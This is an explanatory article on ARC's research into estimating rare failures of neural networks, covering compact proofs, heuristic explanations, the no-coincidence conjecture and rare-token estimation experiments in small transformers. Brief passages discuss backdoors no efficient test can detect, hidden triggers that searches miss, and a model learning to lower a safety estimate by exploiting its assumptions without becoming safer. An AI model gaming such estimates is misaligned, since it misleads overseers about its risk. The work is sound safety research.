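ARC hopes mechanistic estimators can beat sampling on trained networks because sampling can't take advantage of a network's structure. Sampling error depends only on the variance and the number of runs. ARC reasons that if a mechanistic estimator can match sampling even on networks with almost no structure, it should outperform sampling on networks with structure it can use.

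The earlier circuit with 100 input bits, of which only ten matter, shows why ARC doesn't expect mechanistic estimators to beat sampling every time. The circuit outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits, in no particular pattern. With enough time for 512 runs, a mechanistic estimator can check half the combinations and treat the rest as coin flips. Its squared error is then about a quarter of the sampler's, a modest improvement. With 1,024 runs, it can check every combination and get the exact answer, while the sampler still has a typical error of 1.6 percentage points. The estimator's advantage comes entirely from the advice that the other 90 bits don't matter.

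The step from matching random sampling to beating it is a conjecture that the formal conditions don't imply. Random sampling meets the time and accuracy requirements for every network, so an estimator can meet them without beating sampling. ARC's argument therefore depends on the further requirement that the estimator be mechanistic. The rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour applies to parts of the network as well as the whole, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. If two neurons fire together on a hundred samples, for example, the estimator can't assume that they are correlated in general. It may choose at random which cases to examine, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them. This rule excludes ordinary sampling, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining methods can exploit a trained network's structure.

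### Good numbers without understanding, and the reverse

*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* praises ARC for setting a clear goal that doesn't depend on who reads the explanation, but its author is not fully convinced that an explanation is just whatever improves an estimate. The article compares ARC's approach to Hempel's account of explanation, which has a well-known problem. Someone can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. An estimator might likewise deduce the right probability from facts that don't produce the behaviour. Testing the estimator on many random contexts makes this less likely, because such facts would have to give the right answer in nearly all of them. Someone who only wants to know how often a model will fail may not care whether the estimate comes from such facts.

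Someone can also understand a good deal about a network and still fail ARC's tests. When a reader proposed an interpretation of one of the AlgZoo networks, Hilton asked whether they could turn it into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. That would require deducing from the weights the correlations that the reader had observed by running the network. Many interpretability researchers would regard the original interpretation as progress in understanding, but ARC considers it incomplete until it yields a numerical estimate.

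Both measures can also miss rare events. An estimator that always returns 0 can pass the accuracy test if the event is rare enough. Surprise accounting is stricter, but only once someone has observed the event. If an explanation gives a one-in-a-trillion probability to an event that happens one time in a million, each occurrence carries about 40 bits of surprise instead of 20.

A reader of ARC's post pointed out that its example starts from the known fact that the circuit always outputs TRUE, whereas developers don't know whether their model will ever do something terrible. ARC suggested starting from a weaker claim that sampling can support, such as that the model misbehaves less than once in a million times, then looking for the best explanation of that claim and using it to calculate how rare the misbehaviour is. In the Boolean circuit, the pattern that explains why at least 99% of the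 outputs are TRUE also shows that all of them are.

But the circuit has only one mechanism, whereas a network might have one that makes it behave well on ordinary inputs and another that makes it misbehave once in a trillion times. The best explanation of the weaker claim could leave out the second mechanism, since including it would add bits without explaining anything that anyone had observed. ARC also suggested explaining the model's overall performance first, then continuing the search with an objective that gives more weight to the relevant rare cases. It was already considering objectives other than surprise accounting for this.

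## Whether heuristic explanations stay short where proofs grow too long

A formal proof that a network behaves well would cover rare inputs as well as common ones, and a computer could check it without anyone reading it. Proofs also give an objective measure of understanding, because anyone can count their steps. But the most obvious proof, running the network on every possible input, would be far too long for a large network. ARC funded an experiment on whether knowing a network's internals makes shorter proofs possible, and used the results to argue for explanations that fall short of proof.

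### Proving that a network picks the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers were identical except for their random seeds. Each had a single layer of attention, an operation that gives some parts of the input more weight than others. They were right 99.92% of the time on average.

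The researchers first worked out how the networks do this. Attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, so a 50 gets nearly 500 times as much attention as a 45. The network then copies the number it attends to most.

They used this account to write 102 kinds of proof, each giving a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Each proof combines a theorem with a calculation. The theorem shows that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design, and the calculation produces a bound for one set of weights. Nearly all of a proof's length is in the calculation, so the researchers measured length in arithmetic operations.

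The brute-force proof checks all 16.8 million inputs. The "cubic" proof checks only sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. A mathematical property of attention ensures that if the network is right on these sequences, it is also right on mixtures of them. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is 64 numbers. "Sub-cubic" proofs also rely on attention rising steadily with a number's size. They group all the numbers well below the largest and assume that the network copies whichever would do the most harm.

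The researchers repeated the work on networks that read more numbers. The table gives average bounds for four and ten numbers.

| Proof | Bound, four numbers | Operations | Bound, ten numbers | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.88% (estimated) | 8 × 10^25 |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million | 91.4% | 270 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million | 67.4% | 8 million |
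| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 34.9% | 2 million | 53.9% | 8 million |

The "mean+diff trick" in the last row shows how understanding can tighten a bound without extra work. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, y and −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10, so the score is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 and −10, so it can guarantee only that the score is at least −10. Someone who knows how the second part varies with y can move that variation into the first part before taking worst cases, which raises the guarantee to 0. For four numbers, this trick doubles the bound with a proof of about the same length.

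Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally left fewer free parameters unexplained but gave weaker bounds. They attribute the weaker bounds to simplifications that don't quite match the network. When a proof reduced attention to a single pattern, the bound was tighter for networks that followed the pattern more closely.

For networks that read 20 numbers, the brute-force proof would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof gives a bound of 88.4% in under two minutes. But the cubic proof is of little use for rare events. Even for networks that read four numbers, its upper bound on the failure rate is almost one in 20, about 60 times the true rate.

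### Harder tasks and automatic tools

Later researchers applied the method to harder tasks, including modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Earlier work had described the inputs and outputs of the main nonlinear layer in networks that do this, but had treated the layer as a black box. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that the layer in effect approximates an integral by a sum over neurons, and backs the explanation with a formal proof. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that proofs for modular addition and related operations gave meaningful bounds, and that more detailed explanations gave better ones.

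The same paper tries to build proofs from features found by a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of all layers together. Such a proof has to account for how the features interact. *Measuring nonlinear feature interactions*, an earlier proposal for the project, therefore derives measures of interaction by working backwards from the assumption that the features are linearly independent. The 2026 paper still lists building a formal compact proof as future work.

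*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that search vision models for circuits that provably agree with the whole model on every input in a continuous region. This guarantee rules out even rare exceptions within the region, which makes it attractive for studying rare failures. But it doesn't cover inputs outside the region, and the model can misbehave even where the circuit agrees with it.

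### Why worst cases pile up

According to ARC, proofs grow long or weak because they have to allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with how the network works. Suppose an output depends on one main calculation plus 10,000 small terms, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01, and the network is right as long as the small terms add up to between −10 and 10. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to 100 or −100, so a proof based only on their sizes can't guarantee that the network is right. If the signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 1 in size, and the chance of it reaching 10 or −10 is about 10^-23.

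Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with networks whose attention pattern comes from multiplying four matrices (tables of numbers). The product is almost entirely one simple pattern, some 600 times stronger than the next. To save work, they simplified each matrix separately and bounded what they had left out. The worst-case combination of the four errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound on accuracy worthless. Multiplying the matrices out would avoid this, but would take the work they wanted to save. They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up across layers.

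A proof would therefore have to show that the leftovers have no hidden pattern, and a lack of structure is very hard to prove. ARC's examples in 2024 included the digits of π, the outputs of cryptographic hash functions and the spread of a gas through a room. Interpretability researchers usually assume there is no such structure. If one curve-detecting neuron feeds into a later one, they conclude that the first helps to drive the second, without first ruling out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the effect.

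### A default guess in place of a bound

With heuristic explanations, ARC wants to formalize the habit of assuming that the remaining parts are unrelated until someone points out a relation, and then revising the estimate.

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried this on a network of the same design that takes ten different numbers from 1 to 64 as input. Wu estimated the network's "soft accuracy", the average probability it assigns to the right answer. For each possible answer, the method tracks the distribution of values through the network, representing each distribution by ten averages, one for each tenth of it. The method computes the attention scores almost exactly, then combines them as if the attention to different numbers were independent. It also treats the separate contributions to the final output as independent when combining them.

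The estimate was 99.992%, and the true figure was 99.990%. The proved bounds for ten numbers were 91.4% and 67.4%. The comparison isn't exact, because Gross and colleagues allowed repeated numbers, counted each answer as either right or wrong, and averaged over 151 networks. But these differences can't account for a gap of more than eight percentage points. The estimate is also much closer on failures. Wu's method put the average probability given to wrong answers at 0.008%, and the true figure was about 0.010%.

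Wu also added random noise to the network's weights to make 100 worse versions. For these, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. They were still closer than the proofs, but a default guess can make the dangerous error of overstating a network's accuracy, which a valid proof cannot.

The estimate isn't much shorter than a proof. It roughly follows the reasoning of the cubic proof, and its running time also grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. In this case, the default guess made the answer far more accurate for a similar amount of work. Wu strongly suspected that the argument also relied on more coincidences than surprise accounting would allow.

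Sudoku is a clearer example of an explanation that stays short. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, estimates the number of completed grids. Each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks must contain every digit from 1 to 9. If we treat these 27 conditions as independent, the estimate is 0.00003 grids. If we start from grids whose blocks are correct and treat the rows and columns as independent, the estimate rises to about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10^21.

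Three blocks side by side contain each digit three times, so if two of the rows that cross them are correct, the third must be too. The second estimate treats the third row as independent of the other two, which makes the estimate too low by a factor of more than 10^17. Counting exactly how many ways each band of three blocks can be filled, and assuming independence only between bands and between rows and columns, gives 6.66 × 10^21, which is within 0.2% of the true count. This explanation fits in a paragraph, while the exact count required a computer search.

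Default guesses therefore save the work of ruling out accidental interactions, but someone still has to find the real ones. Whether that is practical depends on three separate claims: that a short explanation exists, that someone can find it efficiently, and that an estimator can use it efficiently.

### Does a short explanation exist?

ARC's reason for thinking so comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, there should be an explanation that a person could give. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle.

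The principle doesn't apply to small coincidences. Wu checked that the first 100,000 digits of π contain more odd digits than even ones, but this had about a 50% chance of being true and needs no explanation. Hilton suggests judging a coincidence by how long it takes to describe. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 statements, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. A trained network is a far greater coincidence, since almost no random setting of its weights would perform as well.

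ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit maps strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and under a random scrambling each has about one chance in 1,024 of producing such an output. On average there would be about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about 10^-445.

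The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice. For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. The advice's length can grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, and ARC thinks that roughly the circuit's own size is probably enough.

Unlike a proof checker, this checker can make mistakes. If it could never accept a circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. Roughly, NP = coNP means that, for a very broad class of puzzles, every puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none.

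ARC gives an example in which the checker can't avoid mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves the first third of its bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. The untouched bits don't affect whether a violation occurs, so only the 2^n settings of the other bits that end in n zeros matter, and each has one chance in 2^n of producing a violation. The expected number of separate violations is therefore about 1 instead of 2^n, and the circuit has about a 37% chance of having the property. The checker must accept every such circuit that has the property, and if nothing but luck distinguishes these from the others, it must accept the others too. Someone who wants a probability can use the 37%, but the checker's acceptance doesn't guarantee that the forbidden output never occurs.

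There is little evidence for the conjecture. Eric Neyman of ARC reports that when ARC generated small circuits with the property as an experiment, they had very obvious structure. Larger circuits might not. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. More would therefore follow from the conjecture if it were true, but the proof doesn't make it more likely to be true.

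Matolcsi found the general principle dubious, and his most worrying example was the Hadamard conjecture. It states that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but in 2025 Matolcsi reported that ARC's researchers had found no simple argument for it. This more or less committed ARC to the view that the Hadamard conjecture either was false or had a simple explanation that everyone had missed. ARC has said that if its own conjecture is false, it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

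### Can anyone find it cheaply?

In his 2022 essay for ARC, Christiano gave up the simple hope that an explanation never needs more parameters than the model, because of patterns like the glider in the Game of Life. He argued instead that a search over random grids should find any pattern that arises often enough to matter.

If we fill a five-by-five patch at random, a particular glider, with five live cells and the rest empty, appears about once in 34 million tries. A random grid of a billion cells should start with about 30 copies, and a search that examines as many patches as the simulation contains will find some too. A pattern that needs 250 particular cells would appear by chance only once in 2^250 patches. It would never appear in the simulation or the search, so it could hardly affect anything.

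The difficult patterns for low-probability estimation lie between these extremes. If a pattern causes a catastrophe but arises only once in a trillion runs, finding it by chance takes about a trillion runs, the same as random sampling. Christiano's argument covers patterns common enough to have a large effect on typical behaviour. Finding a rarer one would require deducing it from the rules or detecting it as training introduces it.

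One-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, are a harder case. Suppose such a function turns 100-bit strings into 300-bit strings. It can produce at most one in 2^200 of the possible outputs, so it would be an extreme coincidence for a given 300-bit string to be among them. If the string is among them, the 100-bit input that produces it is a short explanation, which anyone can check by running the function once. The person who made the string knew this input from the start, but someone who has only the output might need around 2^100 tries, or 10^30, to find it.

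Most computer scientists believe that one-way functions exist. Wu therefore doubts that every coincidence someone can produce with little computation has an explanation that others can find with little computation by examining the result. Cryptographers have also shown that, in certain settings, someone can give a machine-learning classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

Wu still has two reasons for hope. The first is that ARC plans to watch training, and someone who saw a backdoor being added might also see its secret key. The second is that gradient descent changes the weights only a little at a time, so Wu hopes it can't add a complete backdoor in one step.

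The other is that the explanation needs to cover only the structure that the model relies on. Part of a network might occasionally output 1 for reasons too complicated to analyse. If training never meaningfully changed that part, the model probably can't have a plan that depends on exactly how often this happens, so a rough guess based on random networks may be enough. This would shorten the explanation considerably, but Wu admits the standard is informal. The shorter explanation also wouldn't help with accidental harm, such as insecure code that a model writes by mistake, which Wu considers a less severe problem.

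### Can an estimator use it cheaply?

An explanation can be short and easy to find but too slow to use. In the AlphaZero example from *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the developers already have a short program that determines the finished network, but an estimator that started from that program would have to repeat the training. Checking a deep network region by region could also take far too long.

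Wu's estimate for the ten-number network took about three seconds. Wu compared it with the true accuracy, but not with an estimate from random sampling in the same time, so the result doesn't show that the explanation required little enough computation to meet ARC's standard. The network also had only one layer, and its structure was already well understood.

ARC's possible answer for AlphaZero is a series of programs that get faster as they get longer. The most useful explanation of a network may therefore be much longer than the shortest one. ARC can accept that as long as the explanation is about as small as the network, but nobody has shown that an explanation of that size would be fast enough.

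## Importance sampling against activation extrapolation in small transformers

Nobody has yet given an estimator an explanation of a whole language model, so the existing experiments compare much simpler methods. In the main one, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wu and Hilton compared two methods that search for inputs causing a rare event with two that don't need to find such inputs.

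### The models and the rare event

The models were transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web pages and Python code. Each takes a string of tokens, gives every token in its 48,262-token vocabulary a score called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest logit. The same input always produces the same output, so all the randomness comes from the input.

Wu and Hilton defined eight distributions of input strings, each 21 to 34 tokens long. In one, the strings are made of hexadecimal characters. Others use English words, Spanish words or Python fragments, and in another the strings begin with "He screamed" or "She screamed" and continue in capital letters. They drew each token independently, so the English inputs read like "shooting everyone Cor George around responsive employees". They developed and finalised their methods on four of the distributions before trying the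 other four, which gave similar results.

The rare event is that the model outputs a particular target token. To estimate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. A token with probability 10^-9 appears only about four times in that many runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* puts the standard error of its estimated probability at about 48%.

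### Searching for inputs that produce the target

The two importance sampling methods differ in how they alter the input distribution to favour the target. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the odds of each input token separately. It uses the gradient of the target's logit, which approximates how much that logit would rise or fall if a different token stood at a given position. If pᵢ(x) is the original probability of token x at position i, and sᵢ(x) is the token's average effect on the target's logit, the new probability is proportional to

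pᵢ(x) · e^(sᵢ(x)/T).

The temperature T sets how strongly the method favours tokens that raise the target's logit. At T = 1, if one token raises the logit by 2 more than another, the method multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 7.4.

The effects have to be averaged over inputs from the new distribution, which depends on the effects. ITGIS therefore starts from the original distribution. It draws a batch of 256 inputs and updates the effects, and repeats these two steps 256 times. Its final answer is the average of the reweighted estimates from all the batches.

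ITGIS can't represent combinations of tokens. For example, if a model outputs the target only when the last two input tokens are identical, no single token makes the target more likely. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) handles such cases by scoring whole inputs. It scales the probability of each input x in proportion to e^(L(x)/T), where L(x) is the target's logit on that input.

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through the possible inputs:

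1. It picks a position at random and uses the gradient to propose a replacement token there.
2. It accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each input about as often as the new distribution requires.
3. It repeats this for 1,024 steps, which it discards, and then records the next 2,048.

The method runs 32 such walks at once. It proposes replacements using a procedure that Wu and Hilton adapted from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

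Both methods require access to the model's weights to compute gradients, and the probability of each input under the original distribution, but they don't require understanding what any part of the network does. But they count only inputs on which the model outputs the target, so if the search finds none, the estimate is zero.

### Extrapolating from the last layer

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random inputs and fits a distribution to what the model computes. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), which Wu and Hilton intended as a simple baseline, uses only the logits. It records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest one on each input, and assumes these gaps follow a bell curve. If the gap averages 12 with a standard deviation of 2, the target wins only when the gap falls six standard deviations below its average, to zero, which would happen on about one in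 a billion inputs. In practice, Wu and Hilton replaced the exact bell-curve formula with a similar one whose four constants they fitted to the true probabilities.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the model's final activations, a list of 512 numbers that the model multiplies by a fixed matrix to get the logits. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the final activations for each.
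2. Rescale and rotate the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated.
3. Find the shortest vector in this rescaled space that would make the model output the target. If the activations followed a bell curve, this would be the least unusual way to produce it.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part a, which lies along that direction, and a part b, which contains everything else.
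5. Combine every a with every b, and report the fraction of combinations that would produce the target.

The last step turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Some of these may produce the target even if none of the real inputs did. For each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so the computer can sort the a's and count how many fall inside instead of checking each artificial sample.

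Combining the parts this way applies the presumption of independence, and it helps only if both parts affect the output. Suppose the target has a probability of 10^-9 and each part follows a bell curve. QLD needs about 32,000 samples to detect the target reliably if the output depends equally on a and b, about 100,000 if it depends twice as much on b, and a billion, as many as random sampling, if it depends on only one of them.

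QLD needs the final activations and the matrix that turns them into logits, but no information about the earlier layers. Wu describes activation extrapolation as a hybrid because it estimates the distribution from samples and uses deduction only for the final step.

### Importance sampling wins

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

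p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so a tenfold error in the same direction counts equally at 10^-5 and 10^-9. The loss is larger for underestimates. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

Several methods often returned an estimate of zero, which would have an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every estimate x to ax^c + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimise the loss on all tokens except the one being scored. This correction removes a method's consistent errors and raises its zeros to a reasonable minimum, but it requires knowing the true probabilities of the other tokens.

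The table gives the average losses over the eight distributions. The first row uses the best constant guess for each distribution as a stand-in for random sampling, which would almost always return zero on this budget.

| Method | Must find a triggering input? | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | No | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | No | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
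| QLD | No | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | Yes | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | Yes | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD at every size, and GLD barely improved on the constant. None of the methods was precise. A method would get a loss of 1.5 if its estimates were all about 4 times too low, or all about 11 times too high.

ITGIS did best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the other two. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The results also varied a lot between distributions. With the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 and ITGIS 2.30 on prompts such as "A for American R for Return", which end by asking for a word beginning with a random letter. On Spanish text, the same model gave 2.19 for MHIS and 1.66 for ITGIS. QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish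 text with the one-layer model.

The methods used only roughly equal amounts of compute. MHIS made about 98,000 model calls per target, including the steps it discarded, and both importance sampling methods also computed gradients. Both need new runs for each target, whereas QLD reuses the same 65,536, so ITGIS needs about 17 million runs for 256 targets. Someone who wants to monitor many rare events at once might accept QLD's larger errors to save compute.

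When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved and then levelled off, still behind the importance sampling methods. They concluded that the main problem was QLD's assumption that a and b are independent.

QLD did worse than importance sampling, but this is weak evidence against methods that use more understanding of the network, because QLD treats everything before the final activations as a black box. It can't detect, for example, that two earlier layers repeat the same calculation. A method that tracked such structure might make better assumptions about which quantities are independent. Wu reports that the researchers' early attempts in this direction, which passed means and covariances through the network layer by layer, did poorly because the real activations were far from bell-shaped, especially for input distributions with only a few possible values.

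### Why ARC still prefers the losing approach

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, which summarises the experiment, says that ARC remains more excited about activation extrapolation. For that reason the researchers didn't try more advanced sampling methods, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to steer partly written text towards a desired result. Such methods might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS, so the experiment may understate what sampling can do.

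ARC's main reason for doubting importance sampling is that it fails when nobody can find a triggering input, as in the earlier hash example. Wu and Hilton's experiment contained no such case, because every target token had already appeared in a few billion random runs. The search could also follow the target's logit, which could rise before the target became the model's top choice. A hidden trigger might give no such signal, so importance sampling's better results on ordinary tokens are weak evidence of how it would do against one.

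QLD would not necessarily do better. If the trigger produced final activations unlike any from ordinary inputs, recombining the ordinary ones would probably never reproduce them. QLD doesn't need to find a triggering input, but its samples still have to contain the components that combine to produce the rare output. A method that identified the trigger condition from the weights would not have this limitation.

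ARC also wants to train models to lower the estimates. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, whereas activation extrapolation wouldn't depend on a successful search. Wu and Hilton tested only the accuracy of the estimates, not this kind of training. A model could also learn to lower a QLD estimate by exploiting its independence assumption, without becoming safer.

Latent adversarial training, an existing method, also trains a model without finding triggering inputs. It changes the model's activations directly until the model misbehaves, then trains it to behave well despite the change. ARC notes that this resembles activation extrapolation with a very simple distribution, the ordinary activations plus random noise.

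The events in the experiment were far simpler than those ARC worries about. A developer who feared one particular word could just block it, whereas a dangerous plan might unfold over thousands of words and involve other computer systems. Wu and Hilton point out that the formal problem can cover more complicated events. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs. Their importance sampling methods rely on input tokens being independent, so they would need changes to handle realistic prompts. QLD and GLD could be used on such prompts without changes.

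### A different ranking in 2026

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison on the same models, distributions and range of probabilities, and both importance sampling methods came last.

The paper made two changes to the original comparison. One corrected an error that had made QLD's code for finding its direction reject some valid solutions. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in this part of their code after running their experiments but didn't expect them to have affected the results. The 2026 paper reports that the correction improved QLD's performance.

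The other change was to score the raw estimates, because a developer who needs an estimator won't have the true probabilities that Wu and Hilton's correction requires. The paper introduces a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. In its balanced setting, a tenfold error in either direction has a loss of about 3. An estimate of zero has a loss of about 30 if the true probability is 10^-9, and about 3,400 if it is 10^-5.

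The paper also introduces Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which applies splitting to the final activations. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors from ordinary inputs, scores them by how close the target's logit is to being the largest, and keeps roughly the top 40% in each round. It then copies the vectors it kept and tries 900 small random changes to each copy. Reaching an event with probability 10^-9 takes about 23 rounds.

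The table gives the average losses in the balanced setting, and the time each method took per target on the two-layer model.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers | Seconds per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 | 408 |
| QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 | 1.3 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 72 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 132 |

The new and old rankings are compatible because the two scores measure different things. Wu and Hilton's score measures how well a method's estimates follow the true probabilities after correcting for the method's usual errors. The new score measures how far the uncorrected estimates can be trusted, so it heavily penalizes importance sampling's estimates of zero.

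The penalty for an estimate of zero is partly a matter of choice, because it depends on a small constant in the loss formula. In the paper, the importance sampling losses fell steeply as this constant increased. Yang and colleagues instead count a zero as an infinite error in their own tests. A sensible tester would read a zero as "too rare for this search to find", which is less misleading than taking the number literally.

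The raw estimates from the two activation methods were also poor. GA-AMLS's loss of 17.3 is what it would get if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110, and QLD's loss of 67.3 corresponds to a factor of almost 1,300. A few very bad estimates may account for much of these average losses.

Which activation method is better depends on how much overestimates matter compared with underestimates. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets, while GA-AMLS is less biased but sometimes gives estimates that are far too low. When the paper penalised underestimates more heavily, QLD had the lowest loss for all three models. GA-AMLS's lead in the balanced setting is also less secure than it looks in the table, because it no longer beat QLD on every model once the paper left out the targets with the least reliable reference values.

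GA-AMLS also took about 300 times as long as QLD on the two-layer model, and did roughly 40 times as much arithmetic as MHIS. The comparison therefore doesn't show how importance sampling would have done with the same resources.

Little other work exists on this exact task. Yang and colleagues report that Cao and colleagues have reduced the compute needed for estimation in this setting. Most of the newer samplers, including those of Yang and colleagues, Angell and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues, keep the prompt fixed and vary the model's answer, so their results can't show which approach is better when the inputs vary.

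The 2026 results strengthen the case for methods that don't need a triggering input. They don't strengthen the case for understanding the network, because GA-AMLS, like QLD, uses only the final activations and the calculation that turns them into logits. GA-AMLS can also reach activations that no real input would produce.

GA-AMLS's worst underestimates seem to come from a poor description of how the activations vary. The method assumes that each of the 512 rescaled activations varies independently, with heavier tails than a normal distribution. In a small test with 12 target tokens, hexadecimal inputs and the two-layer model, one estimate was at least a thousand times too low. That number rose to 11 with normal distributions and fell to zero with a distribution in which extreme values tend to occur together.

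## How far mechanistic estimates have got on random and trained networks

QLD and GA-AMLS use only a network's last layer. In May 2026, ARC published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which describes a method that follows the calculation through every layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a type of network far simpler than a language model. An MLP repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function to each result, usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's width, n, is the number of neurons in each layer.

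ARC's algorithm receives the random, untrained weights of a particular network and has to estimate the network's average output when the inputs follow a bell curve. It never runs the network, whereas a sampler would run it on many inputs.

### Describing a layer by its cumulants

The layer-by-layer method that ARC first proposed for rare events summarises each layer by its means and covariances. These are the first two orders of a series of statistics called cumulants. A third-order cumulant measures how three neurons vary together in ways that their pairwise covariances miss. For example, let X and Y be independent coin flips, each 1 or −1, and let Z be their product. No two of the three are correlated, but X × Y × Z is always 1, so their third-order cumulant is 1. Every cumulant above the second order is zero for a Gaussian distribution, so the higher ones measure how far a layer departs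 from a Gaussian.

Higher cumulants improve the estimate for the earlier toy network, which adds up 100 ReLU outputs and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 75. The true alarm probability is about 5 × 10^-8, but means and covariances alone gave 9 × 10^-10. The third cumulant reflects the total's longer upper tail. Including it through a standard correction formula raises the estimate to about 6 × 10^-9, and the next correction, which includes the fourth cumulant, raises it to about 2 × 10^-8.

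Cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022, carries these statistics through a network:

1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, K.
2. Start with the inputs. They are independent and each has a variance of 1, so all their other cumulants are zero.
3. At each matrix multiplication, calculate the new cumulants exactly. Each new number is a weighted sum of old ones, so its cumulants are weighted sums of theirs.
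4. At each ReLU, approximate. Replace the ReLU with a sum of polynomials that fits it best where that neuron's values usually fall, then use a formula that turns the cumulants going in into the cumulants coming out, leaving out the smaller terms.
5. At the last layer, report the means.

With K = 2, this is close to the older Gaussian method. Higher orders are more accurate but take a lot of computation, because a layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, about 33,000 covariances, 2.8 million third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones.

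The approximation works because each neuron in a wide random network adds up many small, unrelated contributions, so its value nearly follows a bell curve and most of the higher cumulants are tiny. Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once are the exception. The covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, but a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Leaving out terms with repeated neurons therefore causes an error that extra width can't remove, so the 2026 paper handles them separately. When the researchers removed those adjustments, the error stopped falling with width and the method no longer kept up with sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that ARC found these details only because it had made beating random sampling its goal.

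### A speedup that grows with width

For a network of width n, a sampler needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each to reach a squared error of ε², or about n²/ε² operations in all. ARC proved that its best algorithm needs only about n/ε², which is fewer by a factor of n. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and it applies only when the required squared error is at most about 1/n².

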